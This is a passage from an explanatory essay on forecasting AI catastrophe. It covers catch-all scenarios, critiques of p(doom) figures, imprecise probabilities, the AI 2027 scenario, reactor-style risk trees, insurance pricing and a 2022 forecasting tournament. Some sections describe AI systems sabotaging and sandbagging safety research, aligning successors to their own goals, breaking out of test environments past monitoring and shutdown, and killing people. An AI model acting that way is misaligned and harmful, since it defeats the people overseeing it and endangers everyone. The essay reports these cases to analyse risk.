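### How large should the catch-all be?

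Any list of scenarios may omit something, so a forecaster needs a catch-all category for whatever she hasn't listed or can't describe. In the running example, "no catastrophe" already covers every good outcome, however strange, so the catch-all only needs to cover unlisted catastrophes.

One way to size the catch-all is to check how often earlier lists failed. A forecaster could take past disasters for which experts had published a list of threats beforehand, and count how many had a main cause that was not on the list. With few cases, the raw frequency is unreliable, and a frequency of zero would be dangerous. Freitas-Groff handles the same problem for inventions with a rule that adds half a case to each side. If k of n cases were of the kind in question, the estimate is

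(k + 0.5) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 20 disasters had an unlisted cause, the rule gives a 21% chance that the next one will too. If none did, it gives 2.4%. Adding half a case to each side is a convention, and with few cases the choice matters a great deal. Adding a whole case to each side would raise the 2.4% to 4.5%. The result also depends on how someone groups the cases. If 80 threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the rule gives 0.6% for the next invention, but if the same inventions form seven categories, it gives 6% for the next category.

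The fault-tree experiments suggest that a forecaster's first guess for unlisted scenarios will be too low. Students and mechanics gave "all other problems" between 30% and 49% of its correct share, so a forecaster whose first guess is about 10% might reasonably double it. But Fischhoff and his colleagues had deliberately removed common causes from the list, so doubling could be too much for a carefully compiled one.

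If the spread forecaster decides that 20% of AI catastrophes would have an unlisted cause, whether his total changes depends on how he reached it. If he judged the 20% chance of catastrophe as a whole, the total stays at 20%, each of the five named families falls from 4% to 3.2%, and the catch-all gets 4%. If he reached 20% by adding up five figures of 4%, those figures cover only four fifths of the risk, so his total should rise to 25%.

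Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster loses little by reserving some probability for scenarios he hasn't listed. If he keeps his total probability of catastrophe at 20% and reserves a fifth of it for this catch-all, his surprise when a listed family causes a catastrophe is 0.32 bits higher than it would be without the catch-all. If an unlisted family causes one, his surprise about the cause is 2.32 bits instead of infinite.

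Updating a catch-all is harder, because nobody can say how likely the evidence is under causes they haven't thought of. Its probability should usually rise after an event that was very unlikely under every listed outcome. If the event had a 1% chance under each listed outcome, and the forecaster estimates 10% under the unlisted ones, a catch-all of 4% rises to 29%. But the 10% is little more than a guess, so after such an event the forecaster would do better to look for the missing scenario and add it to the list.

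The forecaster also needs to allow for errors in her model of the listed scenarios. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and she would put the risk at 20% if it were. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and more than two thirds of it comes from the possibility of error. She can't take the 10% or the 20% from the model.

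### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

That last point is part of a broader attack by two Princeton computer scientists. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on such figures at all. They reposted the essay in 2026, when p(doom) was getting more political attention than ever. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to giving probabilities for unique events. Their complaint is that nobody has a validated basis for these particular probabilities, and they consider each possible source in turn:

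- **Past frequencies** need a reference class. Insurers have one for car accidents, but extinction through AI resembles nothing that has happened before.
- **Theory** can sometimes replace a direct record. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
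- **Personal judgment** gives answers that differ a hundredfold or more, even among people who spent months trying to persuade one another.

A good record on other questions wouldn't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the correct probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing.

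This is a serious problem when choosing between 1% and one in a million. It matters less for a forecaster who gives 20% to events that happen 1% of the time, because 30 such cases would probably reveal the error. The forecaster would expect about six events, and almost certainly none or one would happen. It is harder to tell whether skill at forecasting elections or wars carries over to AI catastrophe.

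Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. That is plausible, but another of their reasons is weaker. They say that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the high end, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily. In fact, forecasters get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the average of their estimates, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who gives equal weight to risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% should say 3.4%. That is far above the middle estimate but not exaggerated, because it is the correct probability for someone with those beliefs.

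Their political objection is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept. They argue that a stranger's hunch isn't such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage. This objection applies whether or not the estimates are too high. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

A decision can imply a probability even when the forecaster refuses to state one. If a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it is worth buying on average only if the chance of the loss is above 1%. By buying or declining it, a government acts as though it has judged whether the chance is above that threshold. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* makes the point with a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and costs one cent if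 it doesn't, since anyone willing to accept it reveals something about their credence.

One reader made a similar complaint in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The two write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and the reader noted that this is itself a judgment of probability. The reader also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is low but not if it is high.

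A single decision shows only whether the decision-maker's probability is above or below some threshold, and only if we know how they value the outcomes. Even if everyone must act on some probability, it doesn't follow that any particular figure is reliable. Both sides can accept that a minister has to act on some estimate of the risk, and that a survey average gives her little help in choosing one.

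### Using a range instead of a number

Some philosophers think a credence need not be a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the main alternative, in which a set of probabilities represents one person's belief. The set works like a committee whose members each have an exact credence, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. Someone whose committee ranges from 5% to 50% thinks catastrophe is no more likely than not, but has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six with a fair die.

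Forecasters can give a range of probabilities to separate the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much there is). Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses gives heads 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also say 50%, but with no evidence behind the figure. A range of 0% to 100% for the unknown coin shows the difference.

People often treat the two cases differently when they bet. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities can explain both. A range for blue, from 0 to 2/3, can explain them if people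 prefer known odds. (They may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.)

Defenders of exact credences can also represent the weight of evidence behind a probability by how far new evidence would move it. Suppose two people both give heads 50%, one with strong evidence that the coin is fair and the other knowing nothing about the coin. One more toss would hardly change the first person's figure but could change the second's a great deal. A forecaster who gives catastrophe 20% can likewise say how far a year of ordinary news might move that figure. This describes belief well enough, but it doesn't justify the preference for known odds.

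### What ranges cost

When evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates by Bayes' rule. If the range is 5% to 50% and a warning sign is 2.6 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, the new range is 12% to 72%, which is higher but also wider.

A very wide range can prevent a forecaster from learning. Someone who wants to assume nothing might include every probability between 0% and 100%. Whatever new evidence arrives, some of the starting probabilities are so close to 0% or 100% that they barely move, so the range doesn't change. Vallinder examines this problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. The forecaster can avoid it by excluding the most extreme starting probabilities, but then has to justify the cutoff with almost no evidence.

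New information can also make an exact credence vague, which philosophers call dilation. For example, a forecaster might give 50% to a fair coin having landed heads and a range of 10% to 90% to an unrelated claim about AI. A friend who knows both answers then tells her either that "heads" and the claim are both true or both false, or that exactly one of them is true. After the first message, heads is as likely as the claim, so her 50% becomes 10% to 90%. The second message gives the same range, because heads is then as likely as the claim being false. She knows in advance that either message will make her view of the coin vaguer. Critics treat this as an objection to ranges, but Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar effects appear in a much broader class of theories.

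The larger practical difficulty with a range of probabilities is deciding what to do. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10%, a range of 5% to 50% doesn't settle whether to adopt it. One rule allows any choice that at least one probability in the range would justify, so it allows either adopting the precaution or skipping it. Another rule judges each option by its worst case, which here means adopting the precaution, as though the risk were 50%.

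The worst-case rule can also lead someone to refuse a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets offered one after the other. The first costs $10 if some claim is true and pays $15 if it is false. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not the claim is true. But a person whose range for the claim is 10% to 80%, and who judges each bet separately by its worst case, rejects both. Elga concludes that credences must therefore be exact, which Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* disputes. But even Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, concludes that decisions under severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

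### Lohn's partly seen die

A policy brief published in May 2026 proposes separate measures for what the evidence supports and what it leaves open. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

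- **How strongly does the evidence support a star?** Only one side certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- **How far does the evidence leave a star possible?** Four sides have or could have one, so the answer is 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility.
- **How probable is a star?** One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of the die that nobody has seen. For AI, Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe (C) and against it (N). The remainder up to 100% is ignorance (I), and the probability is C / (C + N). Someone with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance gets a probability of 25%. So does someone with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The first thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while the second thinks there is hardly any evidence.

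Separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it and from what is unknown could clarify some disagreements. The two groups in the eight-week study by Rosenberg and his colleagues started with median probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe, 0.05% on his scale, and differ only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. He adds that their written reasons suggest otherwise, since the worried group had its own arguments for expecting a catastrophe.

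The formula for probability still assumes that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the visible ones. Treating each unseen side as equally likely to have a star or be blank would give 5/12, or 42%. Treating the second expert's ignorance the same way would raise 25% to almost 50%. Lohn's scheme measures ignorance, but anyone who wants a probability from it must still decide how to divide that ignorance among the possible outcomes.

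The rules for combining experts are even more sensitive to assumptions. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats 50% as neutral, so it counts each independent expert below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had started from 1% and found independent reasons to raise it to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would give 81%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that people have less practice judging Belief and Plausibility than probability.

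His two extra questions are useful even without the rules. A minister who hears "20%, but most of the evidence that would settle it is missing" has a reason to pay for research and to prefer precautions she can later reverse. If she hears "20%, and we already have nearly all the evidence we will ever get", she gains little by waiting.

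## What does one detailed scenario add to a forecast?

A range of probabilities shows how uncertain a forecaster is, whereas a detailed scenario commits its writers to specific dates and events, some of which they expect to get wrong. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind about AI.

### Two endings from one beginning

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain's AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up its research. Early in 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By March OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers, and by December it has one that is far better than the best people at every mental task.

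In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work. For example, Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its network, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the job badly. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

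The story splits at that decision. In the "race" ending, as Lifland summarizes it in an interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026), the company carries on, and its AIs build successors that share the AIs' goals instead of people's. Robot factories multiply, and the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace deal. In 2030, once the AIs no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 off, return to models whose reasoning they can read in English, and work up from there to a superintelligence that does what they want. By 2030 people are settling the solar system. But AI 2027 leaves open whether the small committee that controls the AIs ever gives up its power. If it never does, even this hopeful ending would count as a catastrophe in the running example, through concentration of power.

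### Why they wrote a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues found most claims about the future of AI frustratingly vague. They argue that describing the whole course of events reveals questions and connections that a writer would otherwise miss. It also lets critics say exactly where they disagree and lets everyone check years later who was right. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

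Another reason, according to Lifland, is that people will read a story to the end and find it more pressing than an abstract argument. This helps spread a warning but is a drawback in a forecast, because vivid stories tend to seem more probable than they are.

The team wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were, and partly because they wanted to know what success would require. For a while they tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer than a few months to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. Their failure is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to arrange, though it may partly reflect the limits of their imagination.

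The story's writers consider some of its main events less likely than not. They had to choose particular goals for the AIs, and Lifland recalls thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that they chose the right ones. He also gives less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. The race ending therefore doesn't mean that he expects extinction.

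### The likeliest story can be too fast

A modal story is more likely than any other single story with the same amount of detail, but it can still be extremely unlikely. Suppose a story involves 20 independent choices, and the writer always picks an option with a 60% chance. The whole story has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000.

In the most likely scenario, an event can also happen much earlier than the forecaster's median date for it. Suppose superhuman AI requires three steps in a row, each with the following made-up probabilities.

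| Time one step takes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Half a year | 15% |
| One year | 50% |
| Two years | 35% |

In the most likely story, every step takes one year, for a total of three years, and the probability is 0.5³ = 12.5%. If one particular step takes two years instead, the total is four years and the probability is 8.75%. But the delay can happen at any of the three steps, so the four-year stories together have a probability of 26%.

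Across all combinations, the chance of finishing within three years is only 30%. The median and the most likely total are both four years. The most likely individual scenario takes three years, a year less than the median, because long delays are more common than time savings. If each step were as likely to take half a year as a year and a half, with one year still the most likely, the median would be three years.

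Using each step's median instead of its most likely value wouldn't change the result here, because both are one year. Lifland describes the same effect in his own forecasts. In the interview, his median for AI that can fully automate programming was about 2032, and his median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was about 2035. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was about 1.25 years.

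The effect shrinks if the steps tend to be fast or slow together. If all three steps in the example always took the same time, the total would be a year and a half, three years or six years, with a median of three. Lifland expects some correlation. If it takes surprisingly little computing power and research to automate programming, the later steps will probably need less too.

### The criticism that nothing goes wrong

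Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) broadly shares the fears behind *AI 2027*, and in the story he finds most likely, people lose control mostly in 2028. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* he argues that repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. Real projects run into trouble, and a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could delay AI by more than a hardware breakthrough could speed it up. He therefore put the middle forecast at around 2030 or 2031 and predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast.

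Lifland accepts much of this. He imagines a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. A writer who always chooses the most likely events for each month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³ = 63%. The team tried to avoid this problem, and he thinks they probably should have included more strange events. But each one would have been improbable, and critics would have said so.

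A writer could draw events at random according to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. A single story written this way would be no more likely to come true, but a hundred of them would include about the right number of wars and breakthroughs, and the stories' end dates would form a distribution.

Harms also says that the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that it rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they don't recommend it as a plan. They and Harms disagree mostly about how much luck it would require.

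The blogger titotal criticized the model behind the dates. Lifland told AXRP that the team changed the model in response to some of titotal's points, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. Lifland rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value.

The model is fragile because of an assumption about time horizons, the length of coding task (measured by how long people take) that an AI can complete. The original version gave a 45% chance that the time horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, and a 45% chance that each doubling would be quicker than the one before. In the second case the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, then all the doublings together take

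6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months,

whatever the time horizon was at the start. If each takes only 5% less time, the total is 120 months. A small change in a number that nobody can measure well therefore moves the date by five years. Lifland counts the difficulty of setting this number among the method's biggest limitations. He defends the assumption itself on the grounds that an AI better than people at every task would have no longest task. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't tell us when.

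### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's writers compared its first year with actual events. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

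| | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other US companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The software score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, though the writers doubted that any company had done a much larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. AI's speedup of software research was behind schedule, mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the story. Harms had been right to object in advance to giving one company a lead of three months or more.

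The overall grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and those did well. Averaging all 15 gives 75% of the scenario's pace, and their median is 84%. The writers first combined the predictions within each category, which gave between 58% and 66% and made their own scenario look worse. This was sensible because they were mostly unsure about what a given amount of computing power would achieve, not about how much there would be.

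An error in the team's published curve complicates the grade for time horizons. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the model in which superhuman programming arrives in March 2027. Someone who had relied on the published graph would think progress was well behind, while someone who had run the model would think it was on time.

The writers graded their own work, so outside comparisons are useful. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey were also too optimistic about the software test, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. They did worse on revenue, expecting about half of what the leading AI companies earned. A reader who reviewed the scenario in November 2025 said they would have guessed a pace of 75–80%. Another reader complained that some predictions were too vague to grade, such as that companies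 would update their models "frequently".

One can also use the grade to revise the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, between about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the grade, 0.65, gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

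This rescaling assumes that the pace of one year will continue, and the writers have since moved their dates earlier. The dates also depend heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. When the writers published their grades, a survey of Anthropic's technical staff had reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. The writers inferred a much smaller speed-up for AI software research as a whole, because computing power also limits its pace.

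### What the grades can't show

The extinction ending and the peaceful ending share every event up to October 2027, so a correct prediction about 2025 isn't evidence for one over the other.

The grades can still affect the probability of catastrophe indirectly. Suppose the concentrated forecaster gives fast AI progress a 50% chance, and puts loss of control at 28% if progress is fast and 4% if it's slow. These average to her 16%. If a year of good grades raises her probability of fast progress to 80%, her probability of loss of control rises to 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 4% = 23%. But the grades don't test the 28%. A sceptic who thinks loss of control is equally unlikely at either speed shouldn't change their estimate of it.

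The years that people can grade first are also the easiest to forecast, so accuracy in the early part of a scenario is weak evidence of accuracy in the last part. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they relied heavily on extending existing trends through 2026, and became much less certain about 2027, when AI starts to speed up AI research. By the time the scenario reaches the committee's vote, they say, forecasting is like predicting the moves of a chess player much better than they are.

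Later events in the story would be more informative. A company catching its best model sabotaging safety research, as OpenBrain does, would be much more likely in a world heading for loss of control than in one where alignment is easy. That discovery still wouldn't show how a committee would vote.

Kokotajlo had written a shorter and less careful scenario in August 2021, about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that he founded the AI Futures Project to produce its sequel. By his team's account it got many things wrong, but it correctly foresaw several developments more than a year before ChatGPT:

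- AI models that reason step by step before answering
- more computing power spent on each answer
- sweeping controls on chip exports
- training runs that cost $100 million

This is a good reason to take his views on the direction of AI technology seriously. But we can't tell how often he was right from a list of successes chosen afterwards, and none of them is about whether AI systems would turn against people.

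### From one story to several

Scenario planning starts with several contrasting futures instead of one. Planners often choose two large uncertainties, combine two possible outcomes of each to make four futures, and check whether a plan would work in all four. They usually leave out probabilities so that nobody can dismiss an uncomfortable future as unlikely. To turn the scenarios into a forecast, someone has to assign probabilities to them.

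| Future | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, states race | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| Fast progress, states cooperate | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
| Slow progress, states race | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Slow progress, states cooperate | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |

The contributions add up to 20%, the figure both forecasters in the running example give. *AI 2027* is set almost entirely in the future described in the first row. That future accounts for 70% of the risk, which is a good reason to study it closely. But it has only a 35% chance of happening, so a government that prepared only for it would probably be preparing for the wrong future.

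Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for alternative scenarios, hoping to cover other possible futures. Lifland was disappointed by how few good scenarios people wrote.

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a project has already failed and explain why, which makes it easier to raise doubts that would otherwise seem disloyal. Barak's essay about what went wrong by 2030 has this form. A pre-mortem can help estimate the share of catastrophes that each family causes, but it provides no evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen, because it assumes the failure. In the running example, it could help to choose between her 80% for loss of control and his 20%, but not to assess the 20% chance of catastrophe that they share.

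### Following an accident through its safeguards

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors, where serious accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency from past cases. They start with an event that could lead to an accident and estimate how often it happens. They then estimate the probability that each safeguard works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path from the event to an outcome. Each path ends in a particular amount of harm, so the complete set of paths gives a severity distribution.

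Suppose AI agents break out of a company's test environment twice a year. Monitoring misses 10% of these cases, and an emergency shutdown fails in 20% of the cases that monitoring misses. The agents then escape both safeguards 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 times a year, or an average of once every 25 years.

That calculation leaves out failures with a common cause. If the agents could disable both safeguards at once in 5% of cases, the rate would be 2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.138 a year, or about once in seven years. The fire that knocked out five cooling systems at Browns Ferry was a failure of this kind. Such failures are a particular concern with AI because an agent might deliberately look for a way to cause one. Reactor engineers also have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for safeguards against AI more capable than today's.

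### Asking insurers to price a catastrophe

Engineers can only analyse accidents that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep identifying new ones, in which one group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and another estimates their probability and cost.

They take their model from American terrorism insurance. Under a government programme, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Although no such attack had ever happened, an insurer could use these details to look up which buildings and workers it covered nearby.

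Carpenter and colleagues would repeat this for AI in rounds:

1. An agency writes a story about one catastrophe, detailed enough to price.
2. Experienced underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the total risk.
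5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

The process divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round moves one catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined group. The unimagined group is the catch-all described earlier, and the process is not assumed to empty it.

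The mathematics comes from insurance. If λ is the average number of events of some kind per year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected yearly loss is λξ. For disasters that have happened, λ is the number of events divided by the number of years observed, and ξ is the average recorded loss. For imagined disasters, underwriters estimate both. The sum of λξ over both groups is the total expected yearly loss from everything people have seen or thought of.

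Here are three invented stories, none of which has happened yet.

| Story | Frequency (λ) | Loss (ξ) | Expected yearly loss (λξ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted thieves cripple a payment system | once in 20 years | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| AI errors shut down a large power grid | once in 100 years | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| An AI-designed pathogen causes a pandemic | once in 500 years | $1 trillion | $2 billion |

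The total, λξ, is $3.5 billion a year. An analyst who relied only on the past would estimate zero. One who casually noticed a fraction π of the imagined risk would be wrong by (π − 1)λξ. If π were 20%, the estimate would be $0.7 billion, which is $2.8 billion too low.

Losses would vary widely from year to year around the average. If events arrive independently and σ is the standard deviation of the loss from one event, the variance of the yearly loss is λ(σ² + ξ²) for each story. The table uses fixed losses, so σ is zero, and the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $46 billion, 13 times the average. About 94 years in 100 would have no loss, so a long period without losses would provide little evidence about whether the estimates were right.

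The same figures also give a severity distribution, expressed as exceedance probabilities. The chance of at least one loss of a given size or larger in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is now the combined frequency of every story at least that severe. Over 25 years, the three stories imply a 79% chance of a loss of at least $10 billion, a 26% chance of at least $100 billion and a 5% chance of at least $1 trillion.

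### Where the method could fail

A story detailed enough to price is almost certain not to happen as written. For example, the chance of a bomb on a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. To be useful, each story must stand for a class of similar events, and the frequency depends heavily on how wide that class is. An underwriter might reasonably give very different answers for car bombs in Atlanta, radioactive bombs in American cities and terrorist attacks in general. If two stories stand for overlapping classes, the agency would also count some disasters twice. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details are enough to judge an event's severity and frequency, but do not answer the question.

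The Atlanta exercise tested only the easier half of the proposal, because insurers had to estimate losses but not a probability. Underwriters can use their own records to estimate property damage from an explosion, but they have no such records for estimating how often an AI will help someone start a pandemic.

The proposal's claim that speculation reduces error also assumes that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero. If they consistently exaggerate, adding more stories can make their total less accurate than the casual analyst's. Carpenter and colleagues recognize this danger and try to limit it by having one group invent the stories and another judge them. People who didn't invent a story have less reason to defend it and can give it a probability close to zero. This is a plausible improvement on Tetlock's exercise about Canada, in which the same experts imagined the futures and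 judged them. But the underwriters would still read a vivid story before choosing a number, and nobody has yet tested how much the separation helps.

The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may inspire others, and a failed power grid can bring down banks and transport. Carpenter and colleagues think that a more complicated version could allow for these links.

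They also want each story to contain a turning point where a different action would have prevented the loss. The committee's vote in *AI 2027* is one. If underwriters gave a probability to each result of the vote, and a range of losses to what followed, the scenario would become part of a distribution. They could also calculate how much a different vote would change the risk. Suppose they put the chance of a vote to race at 60%, and the chance of a catastrophe at 70% after a race and 30% after a slowdown. The risk once the committee met would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%, and anything that made a slowdown certain would cut it by 24 percentage points.

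Terrorists could learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI could use them to find out which attacks people had prepared for and choose another. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, though that would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

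## How accurate have forecasts about AI been, and what does that say about catastrophe forecasts?

Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction as correct, because no one would be left to check it. If humanity survives, the lowest forecast scores best, but only slightly. For example, if one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and another gives it 1%, survival puts the second ahead by only 0.07 bits, which a single lucky guess on another question could cancel out.

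People therefore judge catastrophe forecasts by indirect measures. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends combining early-warning indicators with reciprocal scoring. Early-warning indicators are events that have some connection to the long-run danger and can be checked within a few years. Reciprocal scoring asks skilled forecasters to predict the median forecast of another skilled group, so they can get a score within days, even on a question about 2100.

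An early-warning event may turn out to have little to do with extinction. Reciprocal scoring does deal with extinction, but it measures agreement with other people, so if everyone makes the same mistake, the forecasters who best predict that mistake score best.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both substitutes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters also debated one another. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, used reciprocal scoring for later dates, and rewarded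 written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. They differed most about AI, as shown by these medians from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. "Extinction" includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

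| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern also fits someone who sincerely expects ordinary years followed by a disaster, as Yudkowsky does.

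The experts may not have been typical of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Participants also complained that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback.

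Forecasters who did well at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage at reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another's forecasts, which may only reflect that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

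### Grading the tournament's early questions

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* came out, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
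|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

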